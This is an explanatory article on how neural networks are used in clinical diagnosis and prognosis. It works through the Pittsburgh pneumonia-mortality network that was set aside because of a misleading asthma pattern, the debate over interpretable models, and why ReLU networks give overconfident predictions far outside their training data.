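# Neural networks in clinical diagnosis and prognosis: opaque reasoning and unreliable predictions outside the training data

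## Neural networks in medicine and the two problems they raise

Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions that turn measurements of a patient, such as the pixels of an X-ray or blood test results, into a probability or a label. A computer fits them to past cases. Doctors use them for diagnosis and prognosis. Diagnosis means identifying what a patient has now, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a chest pain is a heart attack. Prognosis means predicting what will happen, such as whether a patient will die within a month or lose kidney function within a year. The arithmetic is the same for both, but a prognosis is harder to check. A pathologist can often settle a diagnosis within days by looking at tissue. Checking a prognosis means waiting to see whether the event happens, and treatment in the meantime can change whether it does.

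Neural networks raise two problems in clinical use. A doctor cannot tell from the numbers inside a trained network why it gave a particular answer. The network will also usually give an answer for any patient, even one unlike everyone in its training data, and that answer is sometimes badly wrong despite high confidence. Both problems are easier to see in a small network.

### A small network, written out

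Suppose a network takes *d* measurements, x₁ to x_d. It first forms several weighted sums of them, each with its own weights and its own constant, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear step. The usual step today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Each result is a hidden unit:

$$h_j = \max\left(0,\; b_j + w_{j1}x_1 + w_{j2}x_2 + \dots + w_{jd}x_d\right)$$

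One more weighted sum, this time of the *m* hidden units, gives a score *s*, and the sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$s = c + v_1h_1 + \dots + v_mh_m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. This probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, gave essentially this formula, but with sigmoids in the hidden units where designers now mostly use ReLUs. They also pointed out that without a hidden layer the formula reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical model in which each measurement has a single weight that a reader can inspect. Hidden units make the model more flexible but harder to interpret. With enough of them, a network can approximate any continuous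 function as closely as one likes, though this is guaranteed only over a bounded range of inputs.

Here is an invented example. Let x₁ be a patient's temperature in degrees above 37 °C, and x₂ the breathing rate above 15 breaths a minute, counted in tens. The network has two hidden units and estimates the probability of pneumonia:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 3), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \quad s = -2 + 1.5h_1 + h_2$$

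A patient at 39 °C who takes 25 breaths a minute has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The first hidden unit outputs 1. The second unit's sum is −1, so the ReLU sets its output to 0. The score is therefore −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. A network that reads scans does the same kind of arithmetic, but its inputs are pixels and it has many layers and often millions of weights.

A program sets those weights by training on examples, each of which pairs a patient's measurements with the right answer. It starts with random weights, computes *p* for each patient and measures the error. A common measure, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) if the patient was ill and −ln(1−p) if not, so for an ill patient an answer of 0.38 gives an error of 0.97 and an answer of 0.90 gives 0.11. Back-propagation, an algorithm that several researchers found independently in the mid-1980s, then calculates how the total error would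 change if each weight moved slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. A very flexible network can end up memorising its examples (overfitting), so developers commonly penalise large weights and check the network on patients held back from training. But the error is calculated only on the training patients, so two sets of weights that give the same answers for all of them have the same error, however much their answers would differ for other patients.

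### How to tell whether a network works

Suppose a trained network has sorted 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, into three groups by predicted risk. These figures are invented too.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 66 | 34 | 66% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 686 | 2% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold the hospital sets. If only the 80% group is flagged, that includes 66 of the 100 ill patients (sensitivity 66%) and leaves 866 of the 900 healthy patients unflagged (specificity 96%). Flagging the 10% group as well raises sensitivity to 86%, but specificity drops to 76% and false alarms rise from 34 to 214.

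The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The network ranks 70,876 of them correctly and ties on 15,448, so the AUC is (70,876 + 7,724) / 90,000, or 0.87. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

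Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match the proportion of patients who had the disease. They match in the two lower groups, but in the top group the network predicted 80% and only 66% had the disease, so it was overconfident. The AUC does not measure this. If the network had predicted 99% for the top group, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.87.

All these figures describe the patients in the test. External validation, which tests the finished network on patients from places or periods that supplied no training data, can produce different figures even if the network ranks patients just as well. If a clinic where 20 in 1,000 people have the disease uses the same network to flag the top group, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the network flags about 13 ill people and 37 healthy ones per 1,000. Only about a quarter of the flagged patients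 have the disease, but the network still estimates their risk at 80%.

### Where medicine uses them

Image reading is by far the largest use of neural networks in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) reviewed all 1,430 entries with decisions up to the end of 2025. Of the 629 radiology devices whose scan type they could identify, 200 were for CT, 124 for ultrasound and 109 for MRI.

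Networks also analyze signals, above all the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Lee and Youn cite work in which an algorithm inferred intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an ECG that showed a normal rhythm. Between July and September 2025, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list gained three products that use the ECG to check for a low ejection fraction, a sign of a weakly pumping heart. Other networks compute risk scores from the blood results, vital signs, past diagnoses and prescriptions in health records.

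Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks. They take in text and give a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Doctors and patients now ask them open-ended diagnostic questions, largely outside the system for regulating medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

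Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the latest count of the list, 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,230 (76%) were in radiology, 154 (10%) in cardiovascular medicine and 76 (5%) in neurology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, has the same total. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of changes to the agency's device pages, confirms that the list was updated on 4 September but gives no figure, so the total comes only from outside counts. It is at least plausible, since Lee and Youn's 1,430 plus the 181 decisions that both outside counts give for 2026 comes to 1,611, and older devices that the FDA added late could account for the other three.

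That total is not a count of neural networks. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* defines machine learning as techniques that train an algorithm to do better at a task from data, which includes decision trees and logistic regression. In an earlier edition of the list, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), the FDA described models ranging from shallow (fewer than two hidden layers) to deep, and a trend towards hybrids of several methods. FDA staff pick entries mainly by AI-related words in the public summaries, and the agency calls the result "not a comprehensive resource". The list includes whole MRI scanners and surgical robots as well as software that reads scans. Each row is an authorisation, so a new version of an old product can be counted again. A place on the list also doesn't show that patients do better,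 since Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission.

The two oldest entries, AutoPap (29 September 1995) and PAPNET (8 November 1995), both screen cervical smears. PAPNET used a neural network to pick out suspicious cells for a person to examine, and it belonged to a first wave of clinical networks that followed the discovery of back-propagation. In *Neural Computation in Medicine*, Dybowski (2000) counted 2 articles on neural networks in the medical database Medline for 1990 and 473 for 1998. The articles covered cancer, dentistry, bacteriology and sleep research, and one group built a network to diagnose heart attacks from clinical data that included the ECG. It was less clear that networks improved accuracy. In StatLog, a large European comparison on 22 data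 sets, traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on 15, including all three medical sets, and a neural method was the most accurate on only one. StatLog's organisers still judged that networks, used with care, were best or near best in almost every case.

### The two problems

Critics in those years already called neural networks black boxes. Their complaint, as Dybowski described it, was that a non-specialist cannot follow how the network gets from a patient's measurements to its output, and so will not accept the output. He granted that an interpretable model, one whose form lets a person read how each input changes the answer, has advantages. Doctors may learn something new from it, and they may spot a mistake when what it has learned contradicts known facts. But he did not think a lack of interpretability should rule a model out. Doctors accept statistical models on the basis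 of testing, and he saw no reason to hold a network to a different standard if it proves acceptably accurate over a wide range of inputs and continues to be monitored.

That is a good argument for cases like those tested, but the second problem concerns cases unlike them. A network's training range consists of the values, combinations of values, and kinds of patient, machine and disease that its training examples cover. An input outside this range is an out-of-range input ("out-of-distribution" in the technical literature), and making a prediction for one is extrapolation. Distribution shift is the more general term for a difference between the training data and the data the network is used on.

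An ordinary network like the one above always assigns its input to some class, whatever the values, as Dybowski and Gant noted. They contrasted it with the radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a stored prototype. A patient far from every prototype activates none of these units, so the program can flag the case as new. The radial network can be nearly as accurate as the ordinary one. Dybowski reported that when researchers sorted brain recordings from nine people into deep sleep, dreaming sleep and wakefulness, the ordinary network got 10.6% wrong and the radial one 11.6%. However, the number of hidden units a radial network needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which is a serious obstacle for anything as large as an image.

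A patient can fall outside the training range in four ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

The simplest case is a value beyond any seen in training. Suppose a nurse enters the temperature of the pneumonia patient above in Fahrenheit, as 102 instead of 39. Then x₁ is 65, the first hidden unit is 64, the score is 94, and the probability differs from 1 by about one part in 10⁴¹. The training data gave no evidence about what the network should do at 65 degrees above normal. The ReLU continues in a straight line, and the sigmoid turns the huge score into near-certainty. Checking each input against a permitted range would catch this error.

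Checking each value separately would not catch a new combination of ordinary values. A pulse of 45 is common in endurance athletes and a temperature of 40 °C is common in severe infections, but a training set may include nobody with both. Such gaps are unavoidable. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so 10,000 training patients cover fewer than one in a hundred of them. The network has to estimate the result for the rest, and it often does so well, but its output looks the same when the estimate is wrong.

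A typical network trained to choose among ten diagnoses assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%, even when the patient has an eleventh disease that was not in the training data. The correct diagnosis is then not among the network's options, and a high probability for one of the ten may mean only that the case resembles that diagnosis more than the other nine.

The last way is a change in the relation between signs and disease. It fits the word "range" only loosely, because every input may look familiar. If ambulance crews start giving paracetamol to everyone with a fever, a normal temperature on arrival becomes much weaker evidence against pneumonia, but the network's weights still reflect the old relation. Inspecting the inputs may not reveal this, since patients with normal temperatures were always common. To detect the change, somebody has to compare the predictions with what the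 patients turned out to have, which may take days for a diagnosis and can take five years for a five-year prognosis.

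## The pneumonia-risk network that was kept from patients

In the mid-1990s a research team centred on the University of Pittsburgh trained a neural network to estimate the risk that a pneumonia patient would die. It was one of their most accurate models, but they decided it was too dangerous to use. They suspected it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals had treated these patients so intensively that few died.

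The team wanted the estimates to help doctors decide whether to treat patients in hospital or at home. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home, and treating them there costs far less, but sending home a patient who needs hospital care can be fatal.

### Eight methods, one set of patients

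Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of estimating a patient's risk of death. Their data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 findings as inputs to the models, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and features of the chest X-ray. The team built the models on data from 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

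The eight methods included logistic regression and a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. A third method learned if-then rules, and a fourth found the most similar past patients and counted how many had died. The other four were a simple Bayesian classifier, a tree of small regressions, and two methods that first identify which findings depend on which others.

The team compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each one rated safest, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%. A doctor might send these patients home, so a death among them is the error that matters most. The eight models' error rates were never more than one percentage point apart, and all were below 1.5% in the safest 30%. The network had the lowest rate in the safest 20%, with two deaths among about 870 patients. But the differences were so small that the team estimated it would take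 between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to reliably distinguish logistic regression from the other methods.

Later accounts make the network's lead sound larger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on these patients, and had scored 0.86 against 0.77 on a second set. The figures for the second set match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study trained its models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The models predicted death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care.

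The best network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression. However, logistic regression had reached 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing its variables had hurt its performance when they added more patients. The rule learner reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. Much of the gap between the network and logistic regression was therefore probably due to one badly built regression model, and the team gave up little accuracy when it set the network aside.

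### The asthma rule

A rule learner produces statements that anyone can read. One of the Pittsburgh rules predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Another rule, which the 1997 paper does not mention, was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, described how the team asked its doctors about this. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. The doctors thought this worked so well that people with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

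This was an informed guess, since nobody had measured the effect of the extra care. Another possible cause is that doctors admitted people with asthma as a precaution, even with mild pneumonia. Because the database included only hospital patients, those with asthma would then have been less ill to begin with, and the 46 findings may not have captured the whole difference. Either way, the low death rate depended on how doctors handled these patients, and it did not show that they would be safe at home.

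The network and the decision involve two different probabilities:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, usual hospital care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, treatment at home})$$

The data can be used to estimate a patient's probability of death under hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the probability at home. Cooper and colleagues recognized this and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, because a trial that sent severely ill patients home at random would be unethical. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. Their findings were well within the training range, but home treatment was outside it because the database contained no patients treated at home.

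Testing on held-out patients could not expose the error, because hospitals had given those patients intensive treatment too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die under intensive treatment and 20% would die at home. A network that predicts 5% has an average cross-entropy error of 0.20 on the held-out asthma patients. Correcting the prediction to 20% would raise the error on the same patients to 0.29, so the more dangerous model scores better on the test. The corrected prediction would have the lower error only if the patients stayed at home, at 0.50 against 0.64. Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, say that on the real data, too, a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting that asthma lowers risk.

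Caruana and colleagues listed three ways the team could have fixed the asthma error alone: retraining the network without asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabelling the asthma patients in the training data as deaths. But the team worried that there might be other errors of the same kind. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, which could lead the network to recommend sending them home. The team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but the team could fix it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

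Neither of Caruana's accounts reports a test of the network itself. A less accurate method had found the asthma pattern, so the team inferred that the network must have found it too. They could easily have checked this directly by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in real patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Doing this for all 46 findings would have taken an afternoon and might well have turned up other suspicious patterns, so the network was easier to inspect than the story suggests. Combinations are harder to check, since 46 findings form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and a pattern may appear only in certain patients.

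### What a readable model found in the same data

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split between training and testing, and fitted a generalised additive model. It has this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left-hand side is the score that a sigmoid turns into a probability. In logistic regression, each function f_j is a straight line, a weight times the measurement. In an additive model, it can be a curve of any shape, which a program fits to the data and a reader can view as a graph. The terms f_ij cover pairs of findings whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a reader can view each as a coloured grid. The program kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model had 56 terms in total. A doctor can find out why a patient has a high score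 by looking up the patient's value on each graph and adding up the results.

The researchers also applied the method to a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823. They compared the method with random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
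|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single findings | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

This comparison did not include a neural network. If the 1990s network's AUC was 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, it was about 0.86, the same as the additive model's. Caruana later described the network and the additive model as equally accurate.

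The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana mentioned heart disease as another example in 2017. He and his colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received faster and more aggressive treatment, but they had not confirmed it. The 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had not known about those patterns when it decided against using the neural network on patients.

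Reading a graph also depends on knowing what was recorded. Caruana and colleagues called one finding "history of chest pain", but in 1997 Cooper and colleagues had listed it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Pain like that could send a patient to hospital early, but it raises a different concern from a long history of heart trouble.

The age graph showed more detail than a single weight could. Age contributed a steady −0.27 or so to the score up to 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other terms cancel out and the baseline risk is 10%, the predicted risk is 7.8% at 40 and 13.6% at 86. The curve also had small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement and changes in health insurance explained the jump at 67, and whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. The curve dipped after 100, which they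 attributed to overfitting because very few patients were that old.

The researchers found a gap in the data after noticing an odd flat stretch in the heart-rate graph. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because the database used zero for both "normal" and "not measured", and it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a patient's true heart rate of 80, the model would base its prediction on a part of the curve with no patient data behind it. An additive model extrapolates as readily as a network does, but anyone who sees its graph beside a count of patients can spot the gap.

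An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana advised against withholding asthma from the model during training, because findings that go along with it, such as wheezing, could then take over part of its effect, where it would be harder to see. He recommended training the model with the suspect finding included and editing the term afterwards. But the expert still has to choose the new value. These patients' records show that the old value is wrong for decisions about home treatment, but not how dangerous asthma would be at home.

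Whether the old value of the asthma term is wrong depends on how the model is used. The value is accurate for predicting how many pneumonia patients will survive under ordinary care, so an insurer that wants that prediction should leave it unchanged.

### Why a network's weights do not explain its answer

The Pittsburgh team could print out all 600 of its network's weights, but Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned. A hypothetical network with two inputs shows why.

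Let x₁ be 1 for an old patient and 0 for a young one, and let x₂ be 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad s = -1 + 2h_1 - 4h_2$$

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no asthma | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Young, asthma | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Old, no asthma | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
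| Old, asthma | 2 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

Asthma raises the risk from 27% to 73% in young patients and lowers it from 73% to 27% in old ones. This reversal comes from the outgoing weights, +2 and −4, and the constant of −1, which keeps the second unit at zero unless a patient is both old and asthmatic. The weights on asthma and age are all +1, so a reader who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that asthma always raises the score.

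Switching asthma on and off would reveal its effect in any one patient, but averaging the results could hide it. With equal numbers of young and old patients, the average change is zero. An additive model without pair terms could not reproduce the table, because a single asthma term cannot both add 2 to the score and subtract 2 from it. A model with a pair term for age and asthma could reproduce it, and a reader would see the reversal in a grid of four cells. The real pneumonia data contained a similar reversal. In the additive model's grid for age and cancer, risk fell with age for patients with cancer and rose with age for everyone else.

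The size of a weight, like its sign, is a poor guide to how an input affects the prediction. If both incoming weights of h₁ are multiplied by 10, the unit outputs 10 times as much, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from 2 to 0.2, keeps every prediction the same. One of the weights on asthma is now 10 instead of 1, although asthma matters exactly as much as before.

That trick works only with ReLUs, and the Pittsburgh network used smooth steps. With the usual S-shaped step, the predictions stay the same if the signs of a unit's constant, incoming weights and outgoing weight are all reversed and the output constant is adjusted to compensate. Swapping the positions of the units also leaves the predictions unchanged. For eight hidden units, this gives 2⁸ × 8!, or 10,321,920, different lists of weights that describe the same function. The weight from asthma to any given position in the hidden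 layer is positive in about half of these lists and negative in the rest.

All the arithmetic for a single patient is open to view. In a ReLU network, the effect of a small change in input *k* on the score is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} v_j w_{jk}$$

where the sum covers only the hidden units that are above zero for that patient. For the old patient with asthma, both units are active and the effect is 2 − 4 = −2. For the young patient with asthma, only h₁ is active and the effect is +2. Each set of active units has its own formula, and a thousand hidden units could in principle form about 10³⁰¹ sets. Real patients activate far fewer, but still too many for anyone to read through. What a large network lacks is a short description that holds for all its patients.

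A hidden unit rarely represents a single condition such as asthma. In the example, h₁ counts a patient's risk factors and h₂ detects whether both are present, so neither represents asthma alone. Dybowski and Gant called this a distributed representation, because all the hidden units take part in every output. In the Pittsburgh network, the information about asthma passed through all eight hidden units and mixed with 62 other inputs. By 2005 the group's best model was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

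Image networks are also harder to interpret because no single pixel represents "asthma" or "enlarged heart". The network represents such features as patterns across many units, and each unit can contribute to many patterns. Researchers try to get round this with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that are supposed to have influenced the answer.

### Do high-stakes decisions need an interpretable model?

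The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to black boxes afterwards. The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation.

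London and Rudin first disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, London wrote that the accuracy of the most powerful methods often comes with less access to the knowledge inside the machine. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists. She holds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. She adds that a readable model can lead to better data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

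Rudin is right about the pneumonia records, since all eight methods performed similarly and the additive model later did at least as well as the others. Caruana goes further, saying the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability no longer exists for data in tables, though he helped develop the additive method he recommends. Neither claim applies easily to scans, where the raw inputs are pixels. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she grants that interpretability is much harder to define there. Three-quarters of the entries on the FDA's list are in radiology, so her strongest evidence concerns a minority of the devices in use.

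Rudin's case against explanations added afterwards is partly logical. If a separate explanation matched the network's prediction for every patient, it could replace the network. If it matches for 90% of patients, it misrepresents the network for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two use the same information. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race, a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first model used race.

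This argument also applies to the Pittsburgh team's use of the rule learner as a guide to what the network had learned. The guess about asthma was reasonable, but nothing in the rules pointed to chest pain or heart disease, which Caruana now believes the network had also picked up.

Rudin also argues on practical grounds that doctors often know things that are not in the database, and can adjust a risk estimate sensibly only if they can see what has already gone into it. Complicated models also require more data entry. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 items will contain a mistake. At that rate, 37% of patients would have at least one wrong entry among the Pittsburgh network's 46 findings, compared with 9% for another of the eight models, which used only nine findings.

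It is less clear how much of these models a person can take in. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. The additive pneumonia model has 56 terms, and the hospital readmission model has more than 4,000. The Pittsburgh rule sets averaged 204 rules. Caruana and colleagues say a doctor need only look at the terms that matter for one patient, often fewer than a hundred. That helps with a single prediction, but someone looking for hidden errors like the asthma pattern has to go through all the terms.

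London points out that a full explanation of a medical recommendation would show how it follows from causes and principles in the field, but medicine often doesn't know the causes. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Like Dybowski before him, London argues that a well-tested algorithm deserves the same treatment. He also wrote, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

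The comparison with drugs is a good one, but the pneumonia network had not been tested to the same standard. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare what happens. The Pittsburgh test only compared predictions with the outcomes of patients whom doctors had treated without the network, so it measured accuracy but not what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions. An equivalent trial would give the predictions to some doctors and not to others, then compare their patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed this in 1997. Such trials are feasible. Their 2005 paper cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

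Even a trial might have missed the asthma problem. Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with asthma, and following the network raises the asthma patients' death rate from 5% to 20%. That would add 7 or 8 deaths to the roughly 110 otherwise expected in that arm. The two arms would typically differ by about 14 deaths by chance alone, so the overall result would probably look harmless. The harm would be much easier to see if the researchers had planned to examine asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to do so, which they could find by inspecting a readable model before the trial.

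The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed in 2021 that trust in a medical algorithm should rest on its reliability, even if nobody can follow how it works. This standard is hard to apply to the pneumonia network because reliability has to be judged for a particular task. The network predicted deaths under ordinary hospital care well, but nobody knew whether it could identify patients who would be safe at home.

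The same uncertainty affects the 2005 study, which estimated that following its best network could save nearly $1.5 billion a year. At the chosen threshold, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Only five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8%) whom doctors had actually treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done just as well at home. The same assumption had failed for asthma. The researchers acknowledged the assumption and called their results preliminary.

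Part of the disagreement comes from confusing several questions. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) distinguish whether a person can read a model, whether it reflects a real biological mechanism, and whether people can probe its behaviour from outside. The additive model's asthma term is readable, but it reflects how hospitals treat asthma, not what asthma does to the lungs. The Pittsburgh network was unreadable, though the team could have probed it.

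Mangalam and Kiyono favour readable methods, but one of their examples shows that people do not always read them. An ECG machine reports the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recover between beats, after correcting it for heart rate. Several short formulas can make this correction, and their results differ enough that the choice of formula can determine whether a doctor withholds a drug. A medical student could learn any of them in minutes, but the doctor reading the result may not know which one the machine used.

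## Intensive-care networks given values they never saw

The Pittsburgh team feared an error in patients whose findings all lay within the training range. Networks can also go wrong when a value lies outside it. Kramer and Leonard described this in 1990, in work on networks that diagnosed faults in industrial plants. They found that a network still assigns a class to cases from regions without training data, but does so arbitrarily. Barnard and Wessels replied in 1992 that neural networks are not suited to tasks of this kind. If they are right, an engineer who expects new kinds of cases should use another method.

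That advice is hard to follow in intensive care, where patients are often admitted because their values are abnormal. A hospital cannot limit intensive care to patients whose blood tests resemble those of earlier patients.

### A potassium level of 8.0

Suppose a network predicts the risk of death from the level of potassium in the blood, which helps to control the heartbeat. The example is invented. All the training patients had levels between 3.5 and 5.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and among them the risk happened to fall as potassium rose. The network has one hidden unit, and training has produced this score, where *K* is the potassium level:

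$$s = -1 - 2\max(0,\; K - 3.5)$$

| Potassium (mmol/L) | Score | Predicted risk of death | Confidence in the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 4.5 | −3 | 5% | 95% |
| 5.5 | −5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 8.0 | −10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

A level of 8.0 can stop the heart. The network predicts a risk of about 1 in 22,000, a more confident prediction than it makes for any patient in the training data. This is because the line continues past 5.5, as it did for the temperature entered in Fahrenheit.

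The training data cannot correct this. Here is a second network, with one more hidden unit:

$$s = -1 - 2\max(0,\; K - 3.5) + 8\max(0,\; K - 5.5)$$

The new unit is zero for every training patient, so the two networks give the same answers and have the same error on the training data. At 8.0, however, the second network's score is +10, and it predicts death with 99.995% confidence. Back-propagation does not favour either network, because small changes to the new unit's weights do not alter the error. Training therefore leaves those weights at their random starting values. A penalty on large weights would gradually shrink the weight of 8 towards zero and bring back the first network. The penalty, rather than any patient's outcome, would then determine the prediction at 8.0.

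Logistic regression would also continue its line beyond the training data. With a constant of 6 and a weight of −2 on potassium, it gives the same predictions as the first network at every level from 3.5 upwards, including 8.0. But a doctor who reads the regression can see that the weight on potassium is negative, and object that high potassium is dangerous. In a network with many inputs, potassium has no single weight. Like asthma in the earlier two-unit network, it might raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others, so a developer who tried 8.0 on a few patients and got sensible answers would learn little about the rest.

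### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this behaviour is close to universal in ReLU networks. Their theorem covers networks that choose among several classes. Such a network computes one score *f* per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the many-class version of the sigmoid:

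$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Within any region of inputs where the same hidden units are active, the scores are straight-line functions of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix *V* has one row of slopes for each class. The theorem requires that in no region does *V* have two identical rows. Then for almost every input *x* there is a class *k* such that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

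If someone multiplies all of a patient's values by a larger and larger number α, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%.

The proof uses the path of the point αx, which moves outwards in a straight line as α grows. The network divides the space of inputs into convex regions, so a point moving in a straight line cannot leave a region and come back. Because the number of regions is finite, the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Except in rare directions where two classes tie, one class has the highest rate, and its lead over the others grows without limit. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%.

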